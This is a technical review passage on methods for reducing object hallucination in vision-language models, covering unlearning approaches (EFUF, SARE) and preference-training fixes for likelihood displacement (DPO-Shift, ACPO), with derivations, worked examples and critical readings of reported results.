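Predictive regularisation raised POPE accuracy from 87.5 to 88.7 per cent on a model with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and from 84.7 to 86.9 per cent on one with 7 billion. The larger model's F1 stayed at 85.8. If half the questions concerned absent objects, as in the standard test, these figures imply that its rate of reporting absent objects fell from roughly 23 to 5 per cent, while its rate of denying present ones rose from 8 to 21 per cent. The main change was that the larger model answered "no" more often. The smaller model's gain came from denying fewer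 present objects, and it reported absent ones about as often as before.

Latent denoising raised the POPE scores of all three models tested by 0.7 to 1.8 points and their HallusionBench scores by 1.8 to 2.4. The gains on POPE were larger when Parikh and colleagues damaged the test images. For Qwen2.5-VL, denoising raised the score from 75.7 to 79.0 under severe blur and from 87.2 to 88.1 on clean images.

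## Unlearning hallucinated objects with a gradient-norm penalty

Unlearning acts on a model's output text, whereas contrastive and denoising terms act on its internal vectors. Researchers collect false phrases the model has written and train it to make them less likely, while training it normally on correct ones. The technique comes from work on privacy and copyright, where developers want to remove particular texts from a language model without retraining it from scratch.

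### Gradient ascent on false phrases

Ordinary training lowers $-\log p$ for each word of an answer. Unlearning reverses the sign for a false phrase of $T$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{neg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid I, \text{prompt}, y_{<t}).$$

Minimising this objective is the same as maximising the ordinary loss, hence the name gradient ascent. At each token, the gradient is $1 - p$ for the false word's logit, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word, and minus the word's own probability for every other logit.

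Suppose the model is looking at a bare tablecloth and gives "fork" 0.7, "spoon" 0.2 and "bowl" 0.1. If training could move the logits by a full step, the probabilities would become 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. But there is no spoon or bowl in the picture either. The loss contains no information about the right answer, so the probability goes to whatever the model already ranked next. (Preference training also lowers a bad answer, but it supplies a better one alongside.)

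In ordinary training the gradient shrinks as the model learns a word, but here it grows as the model unlearns one, from 0.3 when "fork" has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when it has a probability of 0.1. $\log p$ also has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing it down. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe what they call catastrophic collapse, in which text-only models trained this way soon lost all their usefulness and wrote gibberish. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlearners Can Lie* that methods based on gradient ascent still tend to produce repeated symbols when asked about unlearned material. A practical method therefore needs to stop early and use other losses to keep the rest of the model's behaviour from changing too much.

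### EFUF: sorting phrases by image-text similarity

Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *EFUF*, were the first to use unlearning against hallucination in vision-language models. To avoid paying people to label phrases, they used CLIP, the source of LLaVA's image encoder. Their program slides windows $w$ over the image and scores each object $o$ by its best match:

$$S(o) = \max_w \text{CLIP}(o, w).$$

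EFUF tested the score on 200 hand-labelled captions from MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. For LLaVA, real objects averaged 28.6 and hallucinated ones 26.1, so the two groups overlap heavily. The score separates them much better at the extremes, where at most 1.6 per cent of objects above 32 were hallucinated and at most 2.3 per cent of those below 23 were real. EFUF therefore treats clauses with an object above 32 as correct and clauses with an object below 23 as false, and puts objects in between in neither group. These error rates are probably slightly too low, because EFUF chose the thresholds using the same captions.

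EFUF should work better on hallucinations that come from the language prior than on those that begin in the encoder, because it selects phrases to unlearn by their low CLIP scores. A score below 23 means that CLIP detected little sign of the object anywhere in the image. If the encoder mistakes a fold in the tablecloth for a fork, CLIP will probably score the fork higher, and EFUF will then fail to unlearn the false phrase or even count it as correct.

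The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pos}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{neg}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{sent}}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 0.3,\ \lambda_2 = 0.2.$$

$L_{\text{pos}}$ is the ordinary loss on correct clauses, and $L_{\text{neg}}$ is the reversed loss on false ones. $L_{\text{sent}}$ is the ordinary loss on whole answers whose objects have an average score above 27.5, and it preserves the model's ability to write coherent text. Training updates only the projector, for one epoch. This took 3 GPU hours for MiniGPT-4, compared with Xing and colleagues' figures of 8 to 16 for preference training and 20 for reinforcement learning.

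EFUF lowered the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object from 52.8 to 41.9 per cent. Reviewers who read 100 captions found that it fell from 42 to 24 per cent. However, changing the balance between the loss terms to reduce hallucination further can make the text worse. Without $L_{\text{sent}}$, MiniGPT-4 hallucinated slightly less (36.1 per cent of captions against 38.9) but often wrote incoherent fragments. On ShareGPT4V, raising $\lambda_1$ from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the rate from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent but made the model less able to write long, informative sentences.

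### Hallucinations return after further training

Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, briefly fine-tuned an EFUF-unlearned LLaVA-1.5-7B on some of the data that had produced hallucinations. Before this fine-tuning, the unlearned model hallucinated in 41.8 per cent of captions, compared with 49.4 per cent for the original. Its rate rose to 45.8 per cent after 60 relearning examples and 48.9 per cent after 140, reversing almost all of the improvement. This could happen unintentionally, because developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new task, and the new data may overlap with the old.

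Human reviewers saw a much smaller relapse than CHAIR did. They found hallucinations in 24 of 100 captions after unlearning and 29 after relearning, still below the original 42. CHAIR uses a larger sample but recognises only 80 kinds of object. Its scores show a clear relapse on those objects, but may overstate how much hallucination returned overall.

### From a worst-case shift to a gradient penalty

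Fang and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning leaves the model in a "sharp minimum", where hallucinations are rare but a small change in the parameters brings them back. Their method, SARE, adapts sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM to help image classifiers do better on new data, and *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) had already applied it to unlearning in text-only models.

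SARE keeps EFUF's data and its three losses. It evaluates the unlearning loss at the worst point within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters $\theta$, where "worst" means the point at which the false phrases are most likely:

$$\min_\theta \left[\, \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \lambda_1 L_{\text{neg}}(\theta + \epsilon) + L_{\text{pos}}(\theta) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{sent}}(\theta) \right].$$

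Finding the exact worst point would be slow. For a small shift, with $g = \nabla L_{\text{neg}}(\theta)$, a first-order expansion gives

$$L_{\text{neg}}(\theta + \epsilon) \approx L_{\text{neg}}(\theta) + \epsilon \cdot g.$$

The product $\epsilon \cdot g$ is largest when the shift points along the gradient and uses the whole distance allowed:

$$\epsilon^* = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad \epsilon^* \cdot g = \rho\,\|g\|.$$

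Putting this back into the expansion turns the inner maximum into a penalty:

$$L_{\text{neg}}(\theta + \epsilon^*) \approx L_{\text{neg}}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L_{\text{neg}}(\theta)\|.$$

The second term is the gradient-norm penalty. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) adds a term of the same form to an ordinary training loss. The derivative of the norm is $Hg/\|g\|$, with $H$ again the matrix of second derivatives, so the gradient of the penalised loss is

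$$g + \rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|} = g + H\epsilon^*.$$

This is also the first-order expansion of the gradient at the shifted point, $\nabla L_{\text{neg}}(\theta + \epsilon^*)$. SARE can therefore move the parameters by $\epsilon^*$, compute an ordinary gradient there, and never calculate $H$. It applies the result at the original parameters, together with the other two gradients:

$$g_{\text{final}} = \lambda_1 \nabla L_{\text{neg}}(\theta + \epsilon^*) + \nabla L_{\text{pos}}(\theta) + \lambda_2 \nabla L_{\text{sent}}(\theta).$$

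This example uses invented numbers to show one update of the unlearning term alone. The model chooses between "fork" and one alternative, and the difference between their logits is $z = 3a + 4b$, where $a$ and $b$ are parameters. The probability of "fork" is then $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The update starts at $a = b = 0$, where $p = 0.5$, with $\rho = 0.05$ and a learning rate of 0.1.

1. The gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)(3, 4) = (1.5, 2)$, which has length 2.5.
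2. The worst-case shift is $0.05 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.03, 0.04)$. It raises $z$ to 0.25 and $p$ to 0.562.
3. The gradient at the shifted point is $0.438 \times (3, 4) \approx (1.31, 1.75)$.
4. Subtracting a tenth of this from the starting point gives $(-0.131, -0.175)$, where $p = 0.251$.

A plain gradient step would have reached $(-0.15, -0.20)$, where $p = 0.223$. The sharpness-aware step suppressed the fork less.

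### What has to become flat

The example comes out this way because the penalty contains the factor $1 - p$, which grows as the fork becomes less likely. For a single word, the gradient norm splits into two factors:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \log p\| = (1-p)\,\|J\|.$$

$J$ is the gradient of the word's logit minus the average gradient of the other logits, weighted by their probabilities. It measures how sensitive the word's logit is to the parameters, relative to its competitors. In the example, $J$ is always $(3, 4)$, so the penalty can fall only if the fork becomes more likely again.

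If unlearning lowers a phrase's probability from 0.7 to 0.1, the first factor triples, from 0.3 to 0.9. The penalty then falls only if $\|J\|$ drops to less than a third of its old value. Unlearning can therefore reduce both the probability and the penalty only by making the logit difference much less sensitive to the parameters.

In a network with more than one layer, two solutions can give the fork the same probability but have different gradient norms. Let $z = ab - 2$, with $a$ and $b$ in successive layers, so that $J = (b, a)$. The fork has probability 0.12 at both $(a, b) = (2, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$. At $(2, 0)$ the gradient norm is 1.76, and a small increase in $b$ raises the fork's probability. At $(0, 0)$ the norm is zero because $a$ and $b$ are both zero. The penalty is therefore lower for the second solution, which does look more like erasure.

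A small $J$ would also explain resistance to relearning. One relearning step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the logit difference by about $\eta(1-p)\|J\|^2$, so cutting $\|J\|$ to a third cuts the recovery per step to a ninth.

But flatness may have a cost when training updates only the projector. Take the simplest projector, a single matrix $W$ that turns each image feature $v_s$ into $e_s = W v_s$. The sensitivity is then

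$$J = \sum_s \frac{\partial z}{\partial e_s}\, v_s^{\top}.$$

The features $v_s$ are fixed because the encoder is frozen. $J$ can shrink if the patches' effects cancel out, or if the fork's logit stops responding to the image vectors. In the second case, the model would have learned to leave out forks regardless of the image. The ordinary loss on forks that are present discourages this, and LLaVA-1.5's two-layer projector allows other solutions, but the penalty does not distinguish between erasing a false association and ignoring the image.

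Zhang and colleagues avoid the growing gradient by changing the unlearning loss. With $r$ as the phrase's probability divided by its probability before unlearning, their loss, NPO, is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right).$$

The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of $\log p$ multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1 and approaches zero as the phrase disappears, so suppressing the phrase is itself enough to flatten the loss. Fan and colleagues mainly used NPO, so their results do not carry over directly to SARE, although they report that SAM also made a form of gradient ascent more persistent.

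They also tested the penalty explanation by comparing methods of making a text-only model unlearn hazardous biology. After unlearning, the model's error rate on questions about the subject was about 0.74 with every method below.

| Unlearning method | Error rate after 20 relearning examples | After 60 |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| NPO with an explicit gradient-norm penalty | 0.61 | 0.43 |
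| NPO with random parameter noise | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| NPO with averaged parameters | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.70 | 0.45 |

If SAM worked only through the penalty, the explicit penalty should have done about as well. It achieved less than a third of SAM's advantage after 20 examples, but most of it after 60. Even with SAM, much of the knowledge came back.

Results from image classifiers are mixed. Tang and Khanna (2025) found in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* that SAM combined with gradient ascent often forgot less than ordinary training did, as in the two-parameter example. Their best method makes the loss on the unwanted data sharper, in a separate part of the network. But they also report that unlearning with SAM resisted relearning better. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared SAM-trained classifiers with others and concluded that flatness alone does not explain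 which models unlearn well.

### How well SARE's suppression lasts

Fang and colleagues tested persistence on two models. They used about 10,000 examples from the original training data for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. The figures are percentages of captions with a hallucinated object.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, EFUF | LLaVA-1.5-7B, SARE | mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE |
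|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| After unlearning | 41.8 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| After 60 relearning examples | 45.8 | 34.6 | 50.5 | 42.3 |
| After 100 | 46.5 | 35.4 | 55.2 | 44.9 |
| After 140 | 48.9 | 34.6 | 59.1 | 45.8 |
| After LoRA fine-tuning | 48.2 | 37.9 | 58.6 | 47.2 |

Relearning hardly affected SARE on LLaVA. On mPLUG-Owl, relearning with 140 examples undid about a quarter of SARE's improvement, compared with 60 per cent of EFUF's. LoRA fine-tuning did more damage than relearning on both models, possibly because LoRA usually changes the language model, while SARE flattens the loss only with respect to the projector. SARE was also more robust than EFUF to a prompt for every identifiable object, with LLaVA hallucinating in 39.9 per cent of captions, against 50.5 per cent with EFUF.

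Human reviewers again saw a smaller difference. After 140 relearning examples, they found hallucinations in 21 of 100 LLaVA captions with SARE and 29 of 100 with EFUF, a difference that could be due to chance.

The paper gives neither the captions' length nor their recall of real objects, so it is unclear whether they stayed as complete. It reports higher BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with human captions, as a sign of quality. But COCO's human captions are single short sentences, so a model can raise its BLEU score by writing less. In the EFUF experiment where ShareGPT4V lost the ability to write long sentences, its BLEU-1 score rose from 47.5 to 63.5. As relearning after EFUF brought back mPLUG-Owl's hallucinations, its BLEU-1 score fell from 52.3 to 45.8, close to the original model's 43.3.

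One of the paper's examples fits this reading. When asked for at least 100 words about a train station, LLaVA wrote fewer than 60 after either form of unlearning. After relearning, the EFUF version wrote about 90, and the added text mentioned people and a handbag that were not in the image. Relearning may partly have taught the model to write long captions again.

Fang and colleagues also scored how much of the important content each caption covers. On LLaVA, SARE scored 92.1 and EFUF 93.5, but the two scores may come from different judges. They used DeepSeek, while EFUF's score matches the one Xing and colleagues obtained with GPT-4. The human-judged rates before relearning also match those in the earlier paper, so part of the apparent relapse in these rates could reflect a change of reviewers. On POPE, SARE raised LLaVA's F1 from 85.3 to 86.7 and lowered mPLUG-Owl's from 85.6 to 82.3.

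### Ablations and cost

The ablation on LLaVA removed whole losses. With only the losses on the correct and false clauses, the hallucination rate was 46.1 per cent. With only the whole-answer loss, it was 37.8 per cent, but the POPE score fell to 70.0. The full method reached a hallucination rate of 34.4 per cent and a POPE score of 86.7. No run set $\rho = 0$ and left everything else unchanged, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of the gradient-norm penalty.

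EFUF is nearly that comparison, but Xing and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 0.2, while SARE uses 0.3. In SARE's sensitivity tests, raising $\lambda_2$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the rate from 46.1 to 29.1 per cent. If the EFUF baseline kept its original weight, some or all of SARE's initial advantage could come from the larger $\lambda_2$.

| $\rho$ | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | POPE |
|---|---|---|
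| 0.01 | 44.0 | 70.0 |
| 0.05 | 29.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.10 | 29.5 | 70.6 |
| 0.15 | 50.2 | 89.2 |

The hallucination rate at the default of 0.05 is five points lower than in the main results, and the paper does not explain why. The jump at 0.15 is also odd. Fang and colleagues attribute it to a large shift that pushes the parameters too far from a good solution, but a damaged model would not score 89.2 on POPE. At 0.15, the model's hallucination rate and BLEU scores are close to those of the original LLaVA, as if training had changed very little. The same pattern appears when $\lambda_1$ is 0.4 or $\lambda_2$ is 0.1. A developer would have to search for working settings on each new model.

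The researchers also did not measure sharpness, because they thought it would take too much computation. They used resistance to relearning as a substitute, but this cannot show that flatness caused the resistance. Every SARE update already computes $\|\nabla L_{\text{neg}}\|$ to find the shift. Plotting it during training, alongside the same quantity for EFUF, would show whether the penalty falls.

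Training has to stop early because, on mPLUG-Owl, hallucinations kept falling after the first epoch but the POPE score dropped sharply as the model lost its ability to recognise objects. SARE protects the suppression of hallucinations against parameter shifts, but it doesn't protect the abilities that the model should keep. *SAUL* (2026), a later unlearning method, applies a worst-case shift to both.

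Fang and colleagues report that a SARE step takes only 1.07 times as long as an EFUF step, partly because the second pass reuses the encoder's output. That seems low, because the extra gradient must still pass back through the language model to reach the projector, and adding a fourth pass to EFUF's three would add about a third to the time if the batches were equally long. The overhead may be small because the false clauses are short. Even if each step took a third longer, a run on the scale of EFUF's would take only a few GPU hours.

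## Keeping correct answers probable in preference training

Unlike unlearning, preference training pairs each worse answer (rejected) with a better one (chosen). DPO trains the model to widen the gap between their probabilities. The gap can widen even if the chosen answer becomes less likely than before training, an effect called likelihood displacement.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Let $x$ be the image and prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the same kind of goal as the reinforcement learning of Sun and colleagues, a reward minus a KL penalty. The penalty measures drift from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model before preference training. For a given reward $r$, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving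 for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\,\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\right],$$

where $Z$ depends on the image and prompt but not on the answer. DPO assumes that people prefer $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the logistic function. The $Z$ terms cancel in the difference, so $r_w$ and $r_l$ below leave them out. The loss is

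$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = r_w - r_l = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

The margin $m$ measures how much further apart the two answers are than under the reference model.

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model is fixed, so

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right].$$

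The two answers get equal and opposite weights. The logistic factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 at a margin of $m = 2$ and 0.00005 at $m = 10$, so pairs that the model already separates well have almost no effect on the gradient.

### How both answers can become less likely

The loss depends only on the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two outcomes in this invented example are equally good:

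| | Log-probability of chosen answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −25 | −47 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Only the rejected answer falls | −15 | −37 | 2 | 0.13 |

In the middle row, the chosen answer is 148 times less likely than before.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To first order, one small training step changes them by

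$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right),$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. Both answers become less likely if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$ but smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. For example, if $g_w = (3, 1)$ and $g_l = (4, -1)$, the three quantities are 11, 10 and 17. The chosen answer's log-probability falls by $C$ and the rejected answer's by $6C$.

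Captions that share most of their words tend to have similar gradients. If the chosen caption is "a green banana on a wooden table" and the rejected one has "yellow" instead of "green", the opening "a" has the same context in both, so its gradients cancel in the DPO update. The words after the colour have different contexts, and their gradients are similar but not identical. A step that makes "banana on a wooden table" less likely after "yellow" will therefore tend to make it less likely after "green" too. If the rejected caption has the larger gradient, this side effect can outweigh the direct increase in the chosen caption's probability. When Yuan and colleagues trained text-only models on summaries with DPO, the rejected gradient was often larger, and the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries tended to fall.

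This overlap is common in text data. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that $g_w \cdot g_l$ was positive in 71.4 per cent of pairs in the test set of UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers. But the chosen answer becomes less likely only if the product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$.

The probability of the chosen answer can also fall when the two answers share no words. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the average probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Yuan and colleagues had proved that the chosen word should become more likely in a case like this, but their proof assumes that training changes only the last layer. Training a full model also changes the hidden state from which that layer predicts the word.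 The hidden state moves in the direction of the chosen word's output vector minus the rejected word's, and a third word's vector may align with that direction better than the chosen word's does.

### Where the lost probability goes

If the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it, and the DPO loss doesn't specify which. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that an answer absent from the preference data receives no preference signal. Its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other answers.

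Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. In a more realistic test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals to others cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

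The developers of Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization (ACPO), a method from March 2026, argue that when a correct answer loses probability, a vision-language model falls back on its language prior and hallucinates. They call this "visual anchor collapse". The idea is plausible, since an answer that the text alone makes likely does not need support from the image.

There are other explanations. Razin and colleagues' account depends on the geometry of the output vectors, which may favour a synonym, an opposite or an unrelated word. The probability may instead go to whatever answer the model already favoured. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the answer that the reference model produces by always picking its most likely next word. In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues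 blame "easy negatives", obviously wrong rejected answers that contribute almost nothing to the loss but still have large gradients. These explanations don't require a special role for text.

Separating these explanations requires examples where they predict different words. Suppose the picture shows a green banana, the chosen answer is "green" and the rejected answer is "brown". The model's most probable answer is "yellow" without the image, while with the image it ranks "green" first and "lime" second. If training moves probability from "green" to "yellow", that supports the language-prior explanation. A shift to "lime" would suggest that the probability went to the runner-up. A researcher would repeat this test on several hundred held-out images, then check whether models from training runs with more displacement hallucinate more at the same final margin.

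ACPO's evidence is less direct. The ACPO-trained model kept more attention on the image while writing an answer than the DPO-trained model did, by 4.66 per cent on average and 13.9 per cent at the peak. This fits the claim, but attention measurements do not show which words became more probable or why.

### Changing the balance between the two answers

One remedy is to give the rejected answer less weight. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected reward by a constant $\alpha$ below 1:

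$$L = -\log\sigma(r_w - \alpha r_l), \qquad \nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-(r_w - \alpha r_l))\,(g_w - \alpha g_l).$$

With the gradients from the earlier example, the changes in log-probability, in units of the step size, are:

| $\alpha$ | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1.0 | −6.0 |
| 0.95 | −0.45 | −5.15 |
| 0.8 | +1.2 | −2.6 |
| 0.6 | +3.4 | +0.8 |

At 0.95 the chosen answer still becomes less likely, and at 0.6 the rejected answer becomes more likely. Only values between about 0.65 and 0.91 move both in the right direction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive this range for preference losses in general. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and is positive, the range is

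$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_w\|}{\|g_l\|} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_w\|}{\|g_l\|}.$$

(They state it for the inverse ratio, the chosen answer's weight divided by the rejected answer's.) The upper limit can exceed 1, so plain DPO may already be in the range. The range narrows as the gradients become more alike.

Yang and colleagues found that a smaller $\alpha$ keeps the chosen answer more likely but makes the model worse at ranking the two answers. Making the chosen answers more likely also did not reliably improve the model's own answers. For Llama 3-8B, $\alpha = 0.95$ reduced perplexity on held-out chosen answers from 19.0 to 4.5 (lower perplexity means the model finds the text more likely), but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.51 with DPO to 6.44. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the score was 6.74.

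Chen and colleagues adjust the weights during training to keep them near the middle of the range. With DPO, this raised Mistral-7B's average score on six text benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, a large gain because the original run had failed badly. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose original DPO run had trained normally, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3. These results suggest that adjusting the weights mainly helps when training is unstable.

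Other methods add a term that acts on the chosen answer alone. DPO-Positive, which Yuan and colleagues include in their comparison, penalises the model when it assigns the chosen answer a lower probability than the reference model does. The multimodal method mDPO has an anchor term with a similar purpose.

### ACPO's length-based target

ACPO also multiplies the rejected reward by a coefficient, but recalculates it for each batch. The developers first set a target margin that grows with the length of the answers:

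$$\tau = \delta\left(|y_w| + |y_l|\right).$$

The lengths are in tokens, and $\delta$ is a constant. They then choose the coefficient that would make the scaled margin equal the target:

$$r_w - \alpha^* r_l = \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha^* = \frac{r_w - \tau}{r_l}.$$

A clamp keeps the coefficient between 0 and 1 in the theory and between 0.3 and 0.95 in the experiments. A second safeguard stops the denominator from getting closer to zero than 0.00001. With $\hat\alpha$ for the clamped value, the loss is

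$$L_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(r_w - \text{sg}(\hat\alpha)\,r_l\right).$$

The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the coefficient as a constant. Without it, the gradient would be zero whenever the clamp is inactive, because the expression in brackets would equal $\tau$ by construction and the loss would not change with the model's parameters.

Take $\delta = 0.1$ and two answers of 100 tokens each, with a chosen reward of 2 and a rejected reward of −30. The target is $0.1 \times 200 = 20$, and the coefficient is

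$$\alpha^* = \frac{2 - 20}{-30} = 0.6.$$

The rejected answer's gradient now has 60 per cent of the chosen answer's weight. The ordinary margin is 32, and the scaled margin is $2 + 0.6 \times 30 = 20$.

### When the coefficient takes effect

When the rejected reward is negative, $\alpha^*$ falls below 1 only once the ordinary margin exceeds the target. Until then, the theoretical version of ACPO is identical to DPO. By the time they differ, the pair may have almost no influence on training. In the example, the logistic factors are

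$$\text{DPO: } \sigma(-32) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-14}, \qquad \text{ACPO: } \sigma(-20) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-9}.$$

A new pair with a margin of zero has a logistic factor of 0.5, more than 200 million times ACPO's. In this example, ACPO increases the absolute gradient on the rejected answer, because lowering the coefficient shrinks the scaled margin and so raises the logistic factor. Even after multiplying by 0.6, ACPO's gradient on the rejected answer is almost 100,000 times DPO's. Both gradients are negligible, and only the balance between the two answers has moved in the intended direction.

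The experiments use $\delta = 0.1$, so this case is realistic. If $\beta$ is also 0.1, the gap in log-probability must widen by 1 for every token in the two answers to reach the target. The logistic factor at the target is above 1 per cent only if the two answers total fewer than about 46 tokens.

There are three ways the method could still affect training.

- The experimental clamp stops at 0.95. Below the target, ACPO is therefore the same as DPO-Shift with $\alpha = 0.95$, and it does differ from DPO while the gradients are large.
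- The developers compute one coefficient per batch. A batch with a high average margin can contain a few pairs that the model still ranks poorly, and these provide most of the gradient. The batch's coefficient of 0.6, say, would apply to them too.
- Early in training, the rejected reward may be positive because both answers have become more likely. If the chosen reward is below the target, the formula then gives a negative number, which the clamp turns into 0.3. The rejected answer would get much less weight at a stage when gradients are still large.

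The second and third could matter a great deal, but the gradient argument describes a different mechanism. Logging the coefficient and the logistic factor for each pair would show how often they occur.

### Results on InternVL3

The developers trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 private preference pairs. They froze the image encoder and projector and trained the language model for one epoch. Besides DPO, they compared ACPO with four variants:

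- IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed margin.
- SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token.
- β-DPO changes $\beta$ from batch to batch according to how difficult the pairs are.
- DPO-Shift uses a coefficient of 0.95.

#### Reward curves

Under DPO, the chosen reward rose early in training, declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. Under ACPO, the chosen reward ended near +10 and the rejected reward near −20. DPO-Shift's chosen reward rose by about half as much as ACPO's, and IPO's barely changed.

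A chosen reward of +2 is still positive, so on average the chosen answers were more likely after DPO than under the reference model, even though they had lost part of an earlier gain in likelihood. Razin and colleagues define displacement as a fall below the starting value, so the DPO run did not show displacement on average, although individual pairs may have.

ACPO's final rewards also limit how long the answers could have been, provided the coefficient was between its clamps at the end of training. The target was then between $10 + 0.3 \times 20 = 16$ and $10 + 0.95 \times 20 = 29$, which means 160 to 290 tokens for the two answers together. If the answers were longer, the coefficient would have stayed at 0.95, and ACPO should have behaved like DPO-Shift.

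The gap between ACPO and DPO-Shift may instead come from how the baseline was implemented. The ACPO paper describes DPO-Shift as adding a constant offset to the margin, but the original method multiplies the rejected reward by a factor. An offset would leave the two answers with equal weights. If the experiments used an offset, they did not test DPO-Shift, and multiplying the rejected reward by a constant 0.95 might have matched ACPO.

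#### Hallucination scores

These are the scores on POPE:

| Training | InternVL3-14B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| SimPO | 87.81 | 83.26 |
| β-DPO | 87.23 | 79.99 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

ACPO avoided the damage that DPO did to both models, but it improved on the original models by only 0.7 and 0.5 points. Its lead over DPO-Shift was 0.2 points on the larger model and 2.5 on the smaller one. Using resampling, the developers report that ACPO's gains over DPO on the main hallucination tests are statistically significant ($p < 0.01$). This analysis accounts for chance in the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, and it does not establish whether ACPO beats DPO-Shift.

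The 14B model also scored highest in the comparison on HallusionBench (70.0) and AMBER (90.79). ACPO's largest gain in that comparison was on MM-IFEval, a test of instruction following, where the score rose from 0.480 to 0.570, while DPO reached 0.500. Part of ACPO's benefit may therefore have little to do with images.

The POPE scores do not closely follow the chosen reward. DPO-Shift had about half of ACPO's gain in chosen reward but nearly the same POPE score on the 14B model. IPO's chosen reward hardly changed, yet IPO scored higher on POPE than DPO, whose chosen reward ended above zero. If hallucination were mainly caused by chosen answers becoming less probable, one would expect the scores to follow the chosen reward more closely.

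#### Ablations

| Version (14B) | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACPO | 0.830 | 89.22 |
| Coefficient fixed at 1 | 0.830 | 86.89 |
| Fixed target instead of a length-based one | 0.808 | 88.51 |

Fixing the coefficient at 1 turns ACPO into DPO, so the second row repeats the main comparison. It shows that some change in the balance helped on POPE, but not whether the coefficient has to adapt.

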